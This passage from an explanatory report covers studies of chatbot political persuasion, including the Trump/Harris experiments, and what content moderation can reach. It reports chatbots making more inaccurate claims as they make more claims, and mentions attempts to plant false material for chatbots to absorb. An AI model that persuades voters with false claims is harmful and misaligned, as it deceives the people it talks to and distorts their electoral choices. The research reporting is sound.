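Personalisation, which worries people most, added very little. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to increased the effect by about 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, a result that conflicts with the much larger UK experiment.

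Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but the settings that produced the most claims also tended to produce the least accurate ones. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to have made the model more persuasive, because a model told to make things up was no more convincing. They look more like a by-product of a model making more claims than it has evidence for.

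The *Nature* experiment tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) describes how David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Trump or Harris before the 2024 election, then ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports larger effects in Canada and Poland, up to about 10 points among opposition supporters. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

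The shift of 3.9 points measures movement on a preference scale, not the share of people who changed their vote. About one in 25 participants in the United States reported a different voting intention afterwards. The participants had also agreed to take part and knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. A real campaign has to find people willing to argue about politics with a chatbot, which Hackenburg and colleagues call a critical bottleneck. The overall effect depends heavily on how many people take part. For example, if one in a hundred of the other side's supporters had such a conversation, the average shift across all of that side's supporters would be about 0.04 points, and most of that would fade within a month.

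Campaigns have ways to raise that number. They already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and volunteers hold two-way conversations with some people who reply, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). That study found AI more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in this kind of exchange, so replacing the volunteers with AI would be an obvious step. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI had sizeable effects on what people do as well as on their opinions.

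Many voters now use AI to learn about elections. In a survey reported by Xinhua before the midterms, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information through an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. Political groups on both sides have begun tracking chatbots' answers about candidates, and one offers advice on how to change them. CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, has described attempts during the 2025 elections to plant false material where chatbots would pick it up. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, however, chatbots consistently disputed well-known election conspiracy theories.

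Chakrabarti warned about micro-targeted messages in 2018, but he is not on record about persuasion by chatbots.

### What content moderation can reach

Much of this evidence favours judging posts by what they say, as Chakrabarti and Willner's method does, over trying to detect whether AI made them. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a project that documented misinformation about the 2024 US election and found "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made content. People make cheap fakes with ordinary editing or by taking real footage out of context, so even a perfect deepfake detector would have missed them all. A rule against false voting dates applies whether a person or AI wrote the post.

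But a rule like that helps only if the post passes through a platform that checks it. The New Hampshire recording travelled over the phone network. The Iranian stories went through newsrooms, so they would have appeared on a platform only as links to legitimate publications. When a voter talks to a chatbot there is no post, and only the company running the chatbot can check what it says. Campaign ads on social media do pass through a platform, but a person, not a classifier, has to decide whether the platform should block a candidate's own message.

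The method is most useful for ordinary posts in a public feed. Even there, Haugen points out, people can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get through.
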